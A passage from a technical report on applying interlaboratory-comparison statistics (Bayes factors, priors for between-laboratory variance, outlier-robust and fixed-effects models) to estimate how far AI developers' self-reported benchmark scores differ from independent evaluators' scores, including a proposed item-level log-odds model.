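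Operators at laboratory 1 also chose unusual points, but they disagreed with one another. The posterior median for their average difference from their laboratory's own set was 6.8 points out of ten. With so much scatter, the laboratory's set is too uncertain to establish that it differs from the consensus, so Petit and colleagues could call laboratory 1 inconsistent but not biased.

The method would be hard to use on a larger comparison. The brute-force calculation already loops over all of the roughly 29 billion ways to choose 10 points from 55. Shortcuts made the two-level model feasible for these data, but the number of operators per laboratory still strongly limited the calculation. Markov chain Monte Carlo worked for the pooled model, where it gave the leading set 86.9% instead of 87.2%, but Petit and colleagues could not get it to work for the two-level model. Normal models of numerical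 results, such as benchmark scores, avoid this difficulty.

### An interval or a Bayes factor

With numerical results, an analyst can check whether the 95% credible interval for a laboratory's offset excludes zero. In the PCB 28 comparison, the Canadian laboratory's interval did exclude zero, running from +0.5 to +3.7 ng/g. But a normal prior gives no probability to an offset of exactly zero, so the interval shows only which sizes are plausible. To test whether there is any offset at all, the analyst needs a prior that gives some probability to an offset of exactly zero.

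Wübbeler, Bodnar and Elster (2016), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing for key comparisons*, developed a test of whether a laboratory's offset is zero. Mickan, Wübbeler and Li (2025) explain it in *Degree of equivalence for KCs*. The analyst first chooses a probability, such as 0.5, that the offset is exactly zero, and assumes that a nonzero offset comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. In Mickan and colleagues' example, the data lower the probability of no offset from 0.5 to 0.3. The odds of no offset fall from 1 to 0.3/0.7, so the Bayes factor is about 0.43. On the scale they use, evidence for an offset is barely worth mentioning when the Bayes factor is between 0.31 and 1, substantial below 0.31, strong below 0.1 and decisive below 0.01.

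The choice of τ affects the two methods very differently. Suppose we know the true value exactly, and a laboratory's result is z standard uncertainties away from it. The Bayes factor for no offset is then

√(1 + τ²/u²) × exp[−½ z² τ²/(τ² + u²)].

For z = 3, with τ and the offset in units of u, this gives the following results.

| τ | 95% interval for the offset | Bayes factor for no offset |
|---|---|---|
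| 1 | 0.1 to 2.9 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 4.2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.0 to 4.9 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.1 |

The interval excludes zero in every row and hardly changes once τ is large. The Bayes factor moves from strong evidence for an offset to very slight evidence against one. When τ is 100, the prior puts most of its probability on offsets far larger than 3, so a result of 3 is about as improbable with an offset as without one.

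Wübbeler and Demeyer (2026), in *A study of prior sensitivity in random effects models*, found the same contrast in simulations and in CCQM-K53, a comparison of measurements of oxygen in nitrogen. Decisions based on credible intervals stayed fairly stable when they changed the prior for τ, but Bayes factors were highly sensitive to it. They also simulated new data from the fitted models to check whether a decision would hold if the comparison were repeated.

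Bayes factors are still a useful warning about borderline intervals. At z = 2, where an unshrunk 95% interval just excludes zero, the Bayes factor is at least 0.45 for any choice of τ, and at z = 2.4 it is at least 0.22. Metrologists who compare flow meters treat differences between 1 and 1.2 times their 95% uncertainty, roughly z = 2 to 2.4, as a warning rather than a failure. Mickan and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian test supports this practice.

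For an AI developer's offset, the interval is a safer basis for a claim than a Bayes factor, because little is known about how much evaluators typically differ. A Bayes factor would mean little unless the analyst reported it for a range of values of τ.

### Estimating τ from a few laboratories

τ cannot be estimated precisely from only five to ten laboratories. Even without random error in the measurements, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the standard deviation of the results with five laboratories, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Random error widens the interval further, and the lower end often reaches zero.

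Possolo, Koepke and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, give an example in which four laboratories measured about 227 mg/kg of tin in tomato paste. Cochran's test, which checks whether the Q in the DerSimonian–Laird method is larger than chance would explain, found no significant disagreement (p = 0.27). But the 95% interval for τ ran from 0 to 8.8 mg/kg, with an upper end eight times the median stated uncertainty. Four results were too few to reveal moderate disagreement, so the test did not show that the laboratories agreed. Possolo and colleagues regard any comparison with fewer than ten laboratories as small for this test. They suggest a lenient 10% threshold, because missing real dark uncertainty does more harm than assuming some that isn't there.

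The prior for τ therefore matters. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, demonstrated serious problems with the inverse-gamma distribution, which statisticians had used as a supposedly noninformative prior. He suggested a uniform prior on τ, or a prior from the half-t family when there are few groups. That family includes the half-Cauchy and, as a limiting case, the half-normal. Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, argued for the half-Cauchy as the default. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, describes a later move to a half-normal with a scale of 1.

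Both distributions are highest at τ = 0 and fall as τ grows, but the half-Cauchy falls much more slowly. If both have a median of 1, the half-normal gives a 5% probability to values above 2.9, and the half-Cauchy gives the same probability to values above 12.7.

The three laboratories from the earlier worked example, with results of 10.0, 10.4 and 12.0, show what this does to the highest laboratory's offset.

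| Prior median of τ | Estimated offset, half-normal prior | Estimated offset, half-Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| 1 | +0.89 | +0.85 |

The two prior shapes give nearly the same answer when the median is 1. With a median of 0.2, which is low for these data, the half-Cauchy lets the data correct the prior more. But changing the median matters more than changing the shape. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) draws the same conclusion from experience with medical meta-analysis, where minor differences in shape have little practical effect and the range that receives most of the probability matters most.

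Choosing that range requires some knowledge of the subject. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) recommends a prior whose 95% interval covers everything from small to large differences between studies. For log odds ratios, a common measure of a treatment's effect, it uses half-normal priors with scales of 0.5 and 1. Those scales would make no sense for benchmark scores in percentage points. The NIST Consensus Builder sets the half-Cauchy's median to the median distance of the results from their own median, which is 0.4 for the three laboratories. This requires no such knowledge, but it uses the same few results both to set the prior and to update it.

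### One laboratory unlike the others

Suppose ten laboratories each have u = 0.5. Nine of their results scatter exactly as much as their uncertainties predict, and the tenth result is 3.0 above the average of those nine. The DerSimonian–Laird formula gives τ = 0 for the nine alone and τ = 0.93 for all ten.

The tenth laboratory also pulls the consensus up by 0.3, so it is only 2.7 above the consensus, and shrinkage reduces its estimated offset to 2.1. One of the other nine, which happens to be 0.5 below their average, gets an estimated offset of −0.6, although its error is entirely random. The tenth laboratory is 5.7 standard uncertainties from the other nine, but its degree of equivalence is only 2.4 standard uncertainties from zero when the uncertainty includes τ.

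Metrologists at the Measurement Standards Laboratory of New Zealand measured how often this hides a bias in *The Statistical Power and Confidence of Some Key Comparison Analysis Methods* (2021). They tested ten methods on simulated comparisons of 12 laboratories, one or two of which were biased. All three methods in the Consensus Builder detected very few of the biased laboratories. The most successful method was the largest consistent subset, which finds the largest group of laboratories whose results agree within their stated uncertainties and compares every laboratory with that group. It detected biased laboratories about as often as any other method in almost every case, and it passed about 95% of the unbiased ones.

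This is a serious result for finding an offset, but it has two limits. The simulated laboratories were mostly perfect, whereas the random-effects model assumes all laboratories have some offset. The researchers also counted a laboratory as biased only if its degree of equivalence exceeded its uncertainty, which includes τ in the Consensus Builder. An interval for the offset itself is narrower and would detect more offsets.

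Possolo and colleagues reject the largest consistent subset on principle, holding that organisers need a substantive reason to exclude a result, such as the departure from protocol that led to a fifth laboratory's removal from the tin comparison. The New Zealand metrologists reply that this requirement matters when the aim is to establish the true value, but less when the aim is only to check whether laboratories agree.

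The leave-one-out version of the degree of equivalence compares each laboratory with a reference value computed from the others. In the New Zealand simulations, it helped the Consensus Builder methods detect more of the biased laboratories, though still fewer than the simple weighted mean detected. It also gives every laboratory a different reference value, which complicates any comparison between two of them. If two laboratories share a bias, leaving out one still leaves the other in the reference.

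*Laplace Random Effects Models for Interlaboratory Studies* (Rukhin and Possolo, 2010) replaces the normal distribution of laboratory effects with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and so gives large effects more probability. Suppose a laboratory's standard uncertainty, u, and the standard deviation of laboratory effects, τ, are both 0.5. The normal model then estimates a laboratory's effect as half its measured distance from the consensus, so 3 becomes 1.5 and 10 becomes 5. The Laplace model subtracts a roughly constant amount from large distances, √2·u²/τ or about 0.7, so 3 becomes 2.3 and 10 becomes 9.3. With a Student-t distribution, whose tails are heavier still, the amount subtracted approaches zero as the distance grows.

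Possolo and colleagues also include a skewed version of the Student-t, for errors that tend to go one way. For instance, a chemist who fails to extract all the arsenic from a tissue sample will measure too little. An AI developer's incentive to report high scores is similarly one-sided. But results from ten or so evaluators could hardly reveal the skew, since Possolo and colleagues suggest treating fewer than 30 results as a small sample when testing for symmetry.

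Page and Vardeman, in *Using Bayes Methods and Mixture Models in Inter-laboratory Studies with Outliers*, use a mixture model in which most laboratories belong to one group and a few to another. In one version, the main group has a Student-t distribution and the outliers can be anywhere in a wide range. They simulated 1,000 comparisons for each of many conditions. For five laboratories with five measurements each, the table shows how often the 95% interval for the consensus value contained the true value, followed by the interval's median width. The typical laboratory effect was 1.25. In the simulations with one outlier, it was 7.5 from the true value, and in those with three, one was at 15.

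| Model | No outlier | One outlier | Three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with τ known | 96%, 2.2 | 22%, 2.2 | 50%, 2.2 |
| Student-t | 92%, 2.0 | 96%, 4.7 | 52%, 11.4 |
| Student-t plus wide range | 92%, 2.0 | 93%, 2.7 | 90%, 10.8 |

With one outlier, the normal model did badly because its fixed τ could not grow to cover the discrepancy. The Student-t model was reliable but its interval doubled in width, and the mixture was nearly as reliable with a much narrower interval. The mixture also requires the analyst to set the outliers' range. The outlier group takes in ordinary laboratories if that range is too narrow, and the main group keeps some of the outliers if it is too wide. When three of five laboratories were outliers, every method failed or gave a uselessly wide interval. With 20 laboratories and one outlier, the Student-t and mixture intervals differed much less in width,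 at 1.3 and 1.1.

Another approach, model averaging, combines analyses that assume different laboratories are unbiased. Toman and Elster (2010), in *Analysis of key comparisons*, fix the number of laboratories with zero bias, run the analysis for every subset of that size and average the results, weighting each by how well its subset fits. In the New Zealand simulations, this method correctly classified more than 99% of unbiased laboratories but missed many biased ones.

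*Interlaboratory consensus building challenge* (Mana, 2021) applied a related idea to eleven institutes' measurements of radioactive iron. Each model treats each institute's stated uncertainty as either right or too small, which gives 2¹¹ (2,048) possible models. The analysis gave a 66% probability that NIST's stated uncertainty was right. Such a probability is easy to understand, but it concerns the size of a laboratory's errors rather than its offset.

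*Analysis of interlaboratory comparison data using t-distributions* (Forbes, 2015) shows that chance alone can easily produce an apparent bias. Forbes simulated eight laboratories with no bias. By chance, nearly all of one laboratory's measurements fell above the true value and all of another's fell below it, and a consistency test gave a p-value of about 0.002. The traditional remedy, the Birge adjustment, would multiply all eight uncertainties by 1.82. Forbes instead models the measurement errors with Student-t distributions, which mainly widens the uncertainties of the two discrepant laboratories.

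All of these remedies require most laboratories to be sound, so that the unusual ones can be identified. For many AI models, most published scores may come from the developer, so this requirement may not be met.

### Offsets without a distribution

A fixed-effects model avoids τ by treating each offset as a separate unknown number. *Evaluation of Measurement Comparisons Using Generalised Least Squares* (Clare, Koo and Davies, 2012) models a laboratory's measurement as the sum of the object's true value, the laboratory's offset, a random error, and a systematic error whose likely size the laboratory already includes in its stated uncertainty. The offset is any systematic error the laboratory has failed to recognise.

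As in the hierarchical model, the data can't determine the overall level of the offsets, so Clare and colleagues require a weighted sum of the offsets to equal a chosen constant, usually zero. Equal weights make the laboratories peers, while a weight of 1 for one laboratory and 0 for the others makes that laboratory the standard. In the three-laboratory example, equal weights give offsets of −0.8, −0.4 and +1.2. If the first laboratory is the standard, the offsets become 0, +0.4 and +2.0. The differences between laboratories are the same in both cases.

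Toman and Elster (2013) conclude that comparisons between pairs of laboratories are unambiguous, but comparing a laboratory with the true value requires prior knowledge or an extra assumption.

The laboratories don't all have to measure the same objects. Clare and colleagues present a comparison of seven thermometers across 15 laboratories, most of which measured only some of the thermometers. Metrologists can still estimate the offsets if a chain of shared measurements links every pair of objects.

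Clare and colleagues also prove that the recognised systematic errors don't change the estimated offsets, only their uncertainties. In their account, the analyst includes these errors to test whether a laboratory's stated uncertainty is adequate, but leaves them out to estimate the laboratory's total systematic error, so that the offset covers all of it. Estimating a developer offset is closer to the second purpose.

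Without a distribution for the offsets, the model doesn't shrink them, so one very unusual laboratory affects the other laboratories' estimates only through the constraint. However, a laboratory with noisy data gets a noisy estimate, because the other laboratories' results aren't used to make it more precise. The model also can't predict how large a new laboratory's offset might be.

### Many laboratories, many false alarms

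If 26 unbiased laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 74%. Real comparisons have the same problem on a smaller scale. Mickan and colleagues report that in almost 25% of simulated datasets with no bias, at least one laboratory fails its individual check, even when the results as a whole pass a consistency test.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Possolo and colleagues discuss it for the series of tests in their decision tree. For the 26 French laboratories, it would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.19%. Laboratory 25, with a median below 0.1%, would still fall below it, but laboratory 10, at just under 5%, would not. The correction also makes real biases harder to detect.

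A hierarchical model itself provides some protection against mistaking noise for a laboratory effect. When laboratories differ no more than their uncertainties predict, the estimate of τ is small and all the offsets shrink towards zero. In the New Zealand simulations without biased laboratories, the Consensus Builder methods passed significantly more than the expected 95% of laboratories. This tendency to pass laboratories also made the methods miss real biases.

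In the Bayesian test, the correction for testing several laboratories belongs in the prior. If each of ten independent laboratories has a 50% prior probability of no offset, the probability that none of them has an offset is about one in a thousand. Raising that to 50% requires a prior probability of 93% for each laboratory. With that prior, a Bayes factor of 0.1, which is borderline strong evidence for an offset, still leaves a 58% probability that the laboratory has none. Wübbeler and colleagues consider it an advantage of their test that the committee overseeing a comparison can base this prior on its own assessment of the laboratories.

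The number of comparisons also depends on how the analyst chose the laboratory. An analyst who decides in advance to examine one AI developer makes one comparison, while one who examines eight and reports only the most extreme has made eight. With eight comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34% if the tests are independent and no developer has an offset.

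## How far do developers' own scores differ from independent ones, and why?

An AI developer's score for a model may be within a fraction of a percentage point of an outside evaluator's, or differ from it by 20 points or more. Some of the difference comes from the developer's habits. For example, if a developer always gives its models tools that outside evaluators don't provide, its scores will be consistently higher, and that increase should be counted in the developer's offset. The rest comes from chance or from faults in the outside evaluator's runs, which are unrelated to the developer.

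### Causes and their sizes

Epoch AI went through the steps of running a benchmark and collected examples of how much each choice can change the score.

| What differs | Benchmark | Model | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 74% to 80% |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Up to 15 points |
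| Programming interface | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI models | Up to 3 points |
| Programming interface | tau-bench | MiniMax model | 23 points |

GPQA Diamond's questions and their four possible answers are fixed, so an evaluator chooses only the wording of the instructions and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Even so, Epoch AI found that four popular harnesses used four different sets of instructions, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. Two of the harnesses came from OpenAI and differed from each other, so a developer does not necessarily have a single evaluation practice.

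The gpt-oss scores spanned six points, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation between runs with the same implementation. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so at an accuracy of 77%, chance gives a single run's score a standard deviation of up to √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or 3.0 points.

Scaffolds matter much more. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and an agent's solution counts only if the repaired program passes a set of tests. Switching scaffolds can change the agent's sampling settings as well as its tools. Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent good enough for comparing models, but finding out the most a model can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer usually wants to show the most its model can do, so its scores will tend to be higher than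 those of an outside evaluator using a standard scaffold. That difference would be a real developer offset, even if neither party made a mistake. Its size would vary between models, since Epoch AI finds that scaffolds affect weaker models more.

An evaluator's software sends questions to a model through a programming interface, or API. Most companies accept requests in a format called Chat Completions, so an evaluator can test many models with one program. But OpenAI reports better results with its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common format on tau-bench, a test in which a model deals with simulated customers. An outside evaluator who uses the common format for consistency may therefore underestimate some models.

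When a developer releases a model's trained parameters, other companies can host the model. Epoch AI tested five of these open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through various hosts, and all five models' scores depended on the host. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests that came too fast. Amazon's service did not receive the setting that controls how much gpt-oss reasons, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers. If 5% of requests fail this way, a model that would otherwise score 80% loses 4 points. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a score, but other evaluators may not.

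Nearly all of these faults lower the outside evaluator's score. They are also worse for new models, which independent evaluators want to test as soon as possible. A developer that hosts its own model can avoid most of them, so its score may be higher because it is more accurate.

Another habit brings the scores closer together. Evaluators of open models often check a host by trying to reproduce scores they already know. This is sensible, but if an evaluator looks for faults whenever a result is below the developer's and stops once the two match, the evaluator's score is no longer independent evidence about the developer's score.

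Developers sometimes omit items, too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. On all 500, it would score between 66.8%, if it failed the missing 23, and 71.4%, if it solved them all. An omission of this size could therefore raise a score by about three points, but only if the missing problems were exceptionally hard.

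### One evaluator, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation created the benchmark and tests models on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* table lists one score for each model, and the score it lists for Astra is 100%.

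ARC Prize obtained both scores itself, so the 30-point difference does not come from who ran the benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, gives more detail about an earlier model. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

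| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The number of points the harness adds therefore varies, even for one model on one benchmark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Small differences within a column may be due to chance, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

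OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, features the 99.9% score. ARC Prize produced both that score and the 62.7%, but a reader comparing them might attribute the 37-point difference to OpenAI scoring its own model generously. According to the foundation, the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

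OpenAI had already run an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark with these features switched on. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's score was higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.2%. ARC Prize scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% with the official harness, so the first-party score was more than 22 points above the third-party one. The later results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the harness alone could account for this gap.

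### A five-point average gap

Sam Donahue, a fellow of the research programme SPAR, compared first-party and third-party scores across many models and benchmarks. According to SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), first-party scores averaged 5.0 percentage points higher in 194 matched pairs (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55).

A matched pair consists of a developer's score and an outside evaluator's score for the same model on the same benchmark. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes how Donahue found these pairs using three sources. LLM Stats collects scores from developers' papers and announcements, the company Artificial Analysis runs its own standardised tests, and a database from Epoch AI contains both kinds of score.

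These sources often use different names for the same organisation, model or benchmark, so Donahue had a language model group them. It first grouped the names of organisations, so that "Google" and "Google DeepMind" counted as one, and then the names of each organisation's models. It gave every match a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below 0.85, Donahue ran the same prompt three times with increasing randomness and accepted the match if all three answers agreed. Any disagreement led to manual review or rejection. Donahue used the same procedure for benchmark names, and it kept different editions separate, such as the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition.

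Three matching answers from one language model don't establish that the answer is right, just as close agreement between a laboratory's own repeat measurements doesn't establish that they are accurate. SPAR acknowledges that relying on a single verifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could introduce a systematic bias.

Each pair then received a quality tier:

- Gold means that the model, the benchmark version and the evaluation method all match.
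- Silver means that one of the three is uncertain.
- Bronze means that the evaluators are known to have used different methods.

Donahue discarded pairs in which the models or benchmarks differed, and separately flagged any gap more than three standard deviations from the average gap for its benchmark. According to SPAR, the 194 pairs passed the checks on model, benchmark and method.

A difference in method can be part of the developer offset, so it is not simply a defect in the data. A Gold pair shows how far two evaluators' scores differ when they use the same method, while a Bronze pair also includes the effect of the developer's choice of harness or scaffold. If the developer makes that choice every time, its effect is part of the offset, and an analyst who kept only Gold pairs would remove it.

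An internal audit found 27 problems with the study's methodology. The serious ones included arbitrary thresholds for outliers, rough conversions of scores to a common scale, and a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of model variants. That choice can greatly affect the scores. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC Prize's standard harness differed by 45 points between low and maximum effort, so a few mismatched settings among 194 pairs could noticeably change the average gap.

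SPAR's example of a pair is MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer, Xiaomi, and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average, but the average gap is 5.0 points. If the pairs are independent, the interval for that average, 3.51 to 6.55, implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. SPAR also reports that the distribution of gaps is skewed to the right, so some very large positive gaps raise the average. Gaps near zero may therefore be common.

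But the pairs are probably not independent. They come from about 15 benchmarks, with roughly 13 pairs each, and anything peculiar to a benchmark affects all of its pairs. If two gaps on the same benchmark have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 2.2 times as large, by the formula for correlated repeats, and the 95% interval widens to about 2.8 to 7.3. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval is about 1.8 to 8.3. So chance probably doesn't explain the average gap, but the gap's size is less certain than the published interval suggests.

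### How often evaluators disagree

Most published scores cannot be checked against a score from another party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, using the Every Eval Ever repository. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs.

Batzner and colleagues designed the repository to keep conflicting scores side by side, which makes it well suited to finding disagreements. It marks an unknown setting as missing instead of assuming a default. It can also store the model's answer to every item, which would let an analyst check whether two evaluators' scores differ on a few items or across the whole benchmark.

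Reuel and colleagues found that first-party scores without any third-party score were much more common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), where the setup matters most, than on safety benchmarks (0.8%). The developers also published less about their methods. In 180 cases with both first-party and third-party scores, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them. SPAR used different data, but missing settings also complicate its check for matching methods, because a language model then has to judge whether two evaluators used the same method.

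Reuel and colleagues give two very different figures for how often evaluators disagree by more than 5%. They found such disagreements in 7.2% of the roughly 900 combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, but in 51.9% (94 of 181) of the groups in which several organisations reported the same metric for the same model. The 900 can include combinations where organisations reported different metrics or different parts of a benchmark, which makes it impossible to tell whether they disagree. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to how often directly comparable scores differ by more than 5%.

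But even directly comparable scores can differ by chance. Reuel and colleagues apply the same 5% threshold to every benchmark and acknowledge that it ignores sampling variance. Suppose two evaluators each run the same model once, with identical setups, and the model has a 77% chance of answering any item correctly. If the threshold means five percentage points, their scores would differ by more than the threshold at the following rates.

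| Items in the benchmark | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.9 points | 65% |
| 198 | 4.2 points | 25% |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | Almost zero |

Real runs are usually more repeatable than this, because a model consistently gets many items right and others wrong. If it always solved 60% of the items, always failed 6% and had a 50% chance of solving each of the rest, its average would still be 77%. The chance of a gap above 5 points on 198 items would then fall from 25% to about 10%. Averaging several runs would reduce that chance further. Sampling noise probably can't explain all 94 large gaps, but a fair threshold would depend on the number of items and runs behind each score.

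The rate of disagreement also includes gaps where the developer's score is lower, and some of the 181 groups may compare two outside organisations. So a high rate does not mean that developers inflate their scores.

The rate changes over time. By November 2026, when the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* website covered 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, its figure for divergence between parties was 21%. The rate can change even if evaluation practices don't, because a larger collection may contain a different mix of benchmarks and evaluators.

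### Why GPQA Diamond shows no gap

Epoch AI states that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. A lack of precision is unlikely to explain the match. Evaluators usually run the benchmark 8 to 32 times and average the scores. If the developer and the independent evaluator each average 16 runs, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation from chance of at most about 1.1 points, so a five-point gap would normally be visible even for one model. The comparison would be less precise if the developer ran the benchmark only once, but a consistent five-point gap would still show up across a couple of dozen models.

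The most likely explanation is that the gap depends on the benchmark. GPQA Diamond has a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, no scaffold and little room for disagreement over marking. Donahue's average covers about 15 benchmarks, and those with more complicated setups could have gaps well above five points while GPQA Diamond has almost none. The MiMo-V2-Flash pair differs by 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond, which fits this explanation, though one pair is very little evidence.

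Differences in how third parties produce their scores may also contribute. Epoch AI clears errors before it publishes, and its staff know the benchmark well. A company that tests hundreds of models with one standardised procedure has less time to find the best settings for each. Mismatched model variants could also add to Donahue's average, as could selective publication, if developers tend to publish their more flattering results.

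The match on GPQA Diamond does not show that independent tests would reproduce a developer's agentic scores, and the five-point average gap does not justify subtracting five points from the developer's GPQA Diamond score.

### A shared gap and differences between developers

Suppose developer k's offset is δ + d_k, where δ is the average offset across all developers and d_k is how far this developer departs from that average. Three developers with offsets of 5, 5 and 5 points have the same δ as three with offsets of 0, 5 and 10. Donahue's 5.0 estimates δ plus the effect of any faults that the third-party runs share, so it can't show whether developers differ from one another.

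If every developer's scores were five points too high, a ranking based entirely on first-party scores would still be correct, but one that mixed first-party and third-party scores would favor the models with first-party scores by five points. If some developers' scores were more inflated than others', both rankings would be distorted.

Donahue compared developers in the United States with those in China and found no statistically significant difference. The project's home page gives a p-value of 0.29 for this comparison, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13 from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the gaps. Both pages refer to 194 pairs but differ on the number of models and benchmarks, so they may describe different versions of the analysis.

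Neither p-value establishes that the two countries' developers have the same average gap. Even if the pairs were split equally between the countries, which would make the comparison as precise as possible, a true difference of three points would have only about an even chance of reaching significance in a comparison of averages, given a standard deviation of 11 points. The averages could also be identical while developers within each country varied widely.

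SPAR also plots an average gap for each developer, with a 95% interval. If 20 developers had equal shares of the 194 pairs, each average would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest and lowest averages would then typically differ by about 13 points by chance, even if all the developers had the same offset.

The averages also depend on which benchmarks a developer reports. Suppose every developer's scores are 8 points too high on agentic benchmarks and 1 point too high on multiple-choice ones. A developer with 80% of its pairs on agentic benchmarks would have an average gap of 6.6 points, and one with 20% would have a gap of 2.4. The first would seem to overstate its scores much more, even though both have the same gap on each type of benchmark. A fair comparison has to adjust for the benchmark before attributing any difference to the developer.

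Shrinkage can deal with the noise, but not with the mixture of benchmarks. For example, a developer might have an average gap of 12 points, 7 above the average for all developers, with a standard error of 3.5. If developers' offsets typically differ from that common average by 2 points, the shrinkage factor is 4/(4 + 12), or about 0.25, and the estimate of d_k, the developer's own difference from the average, is 1.7 points. Adding the common average of 5 points gives the developer an estimated offset of 6.7 points, though some of that average may come from faults in the third-party runs.

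## How would the interlaboratory model be written for AI evaluations?

In an interlaboratory comparison, every laboratory measures the same thing, so the statistical model needs only a common value, a laboratory effect and an error. AI evaluators test many AI models on many benchmarks, and developers test their own models as well as others'. The average gap between first-party and third-party scores therefore mixes the effects of the AI model, the benchmark, the evaluator and whether the evaluator made the model. A statistical model can separate these effects by describing each answer to each item, with a separate term for each effect.

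### Why log-odds

An answer is right or wrong, so the model describes p, the probability that it is right. Adding an offset directly to p can push it below 0 or above 1. If an evaluator's practice added 5 percentage points, an item with a 97% chance of a right answer would go to 102%. Statisticians avoid this by adding offsets to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%.

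An offset of 0.2 in log-odds raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to 55%, an 80% chance to 83% and a 95% chance to 95.9%. This is a reasonable pattern for an effect like that of a better prompt, which can't help much on items the model almost always gets right. The noise also shrinks near 0% and 100%, because the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%.

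A finite offset in log-odds can't account for failed requests. If 5% of an evaluator's requests fail and count as wrong, the expected score on an item the model always gets right falls from 100% to 95%, but any finite offset would leave it at 100%. An analyst who suspects such failures should multiply p by the share of requests that succeed.

### The full equation

The log-odds that model m correctly answers item i of benchmark b, in run r by evaluator e, are

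θ_m − β_i + λ_e + s_em ω_e + γ_eb + ρ_r,

where s_em is 1 if evaluator e developed model m and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Meaning | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| θ_m | Ability of the model | Normal, shared by all models |
| β_i | Difficulty of the item | Normal, shared by the items of a benchmark |
| λ_e | Evaluator's offset on any model | Normal with standard deviation τ, shared by evaluators of one type |
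| ω_e | Own-model effect | Normal, shared by all developers |
| γ_eb | Evaluator's extra offset on one benchmark | Normal with mean zero |
| ρ_r | Disturbance that affects a whole run | Normal with mean zero |

The first two terms alone make up the Rasch model, which psychologists use to score exams. Most run-to-run noise needs no separate term because the model already treats each answer as a random draw with probability p. The term ρ_r covers events that affect an entire run, such as an outage that lowers its results.

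As in metrology, the data can't determine the overall level of the offsets, so the analyst has to choose it. The natural choice is to set the average λ_e of outside evaluators to zero and let developers have a different average. A developer's offset on its own models is then λ_e + ω_e, plus γ_eb on a particular benchmark. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) similarly gives human graders one distribution and language-model graders another.

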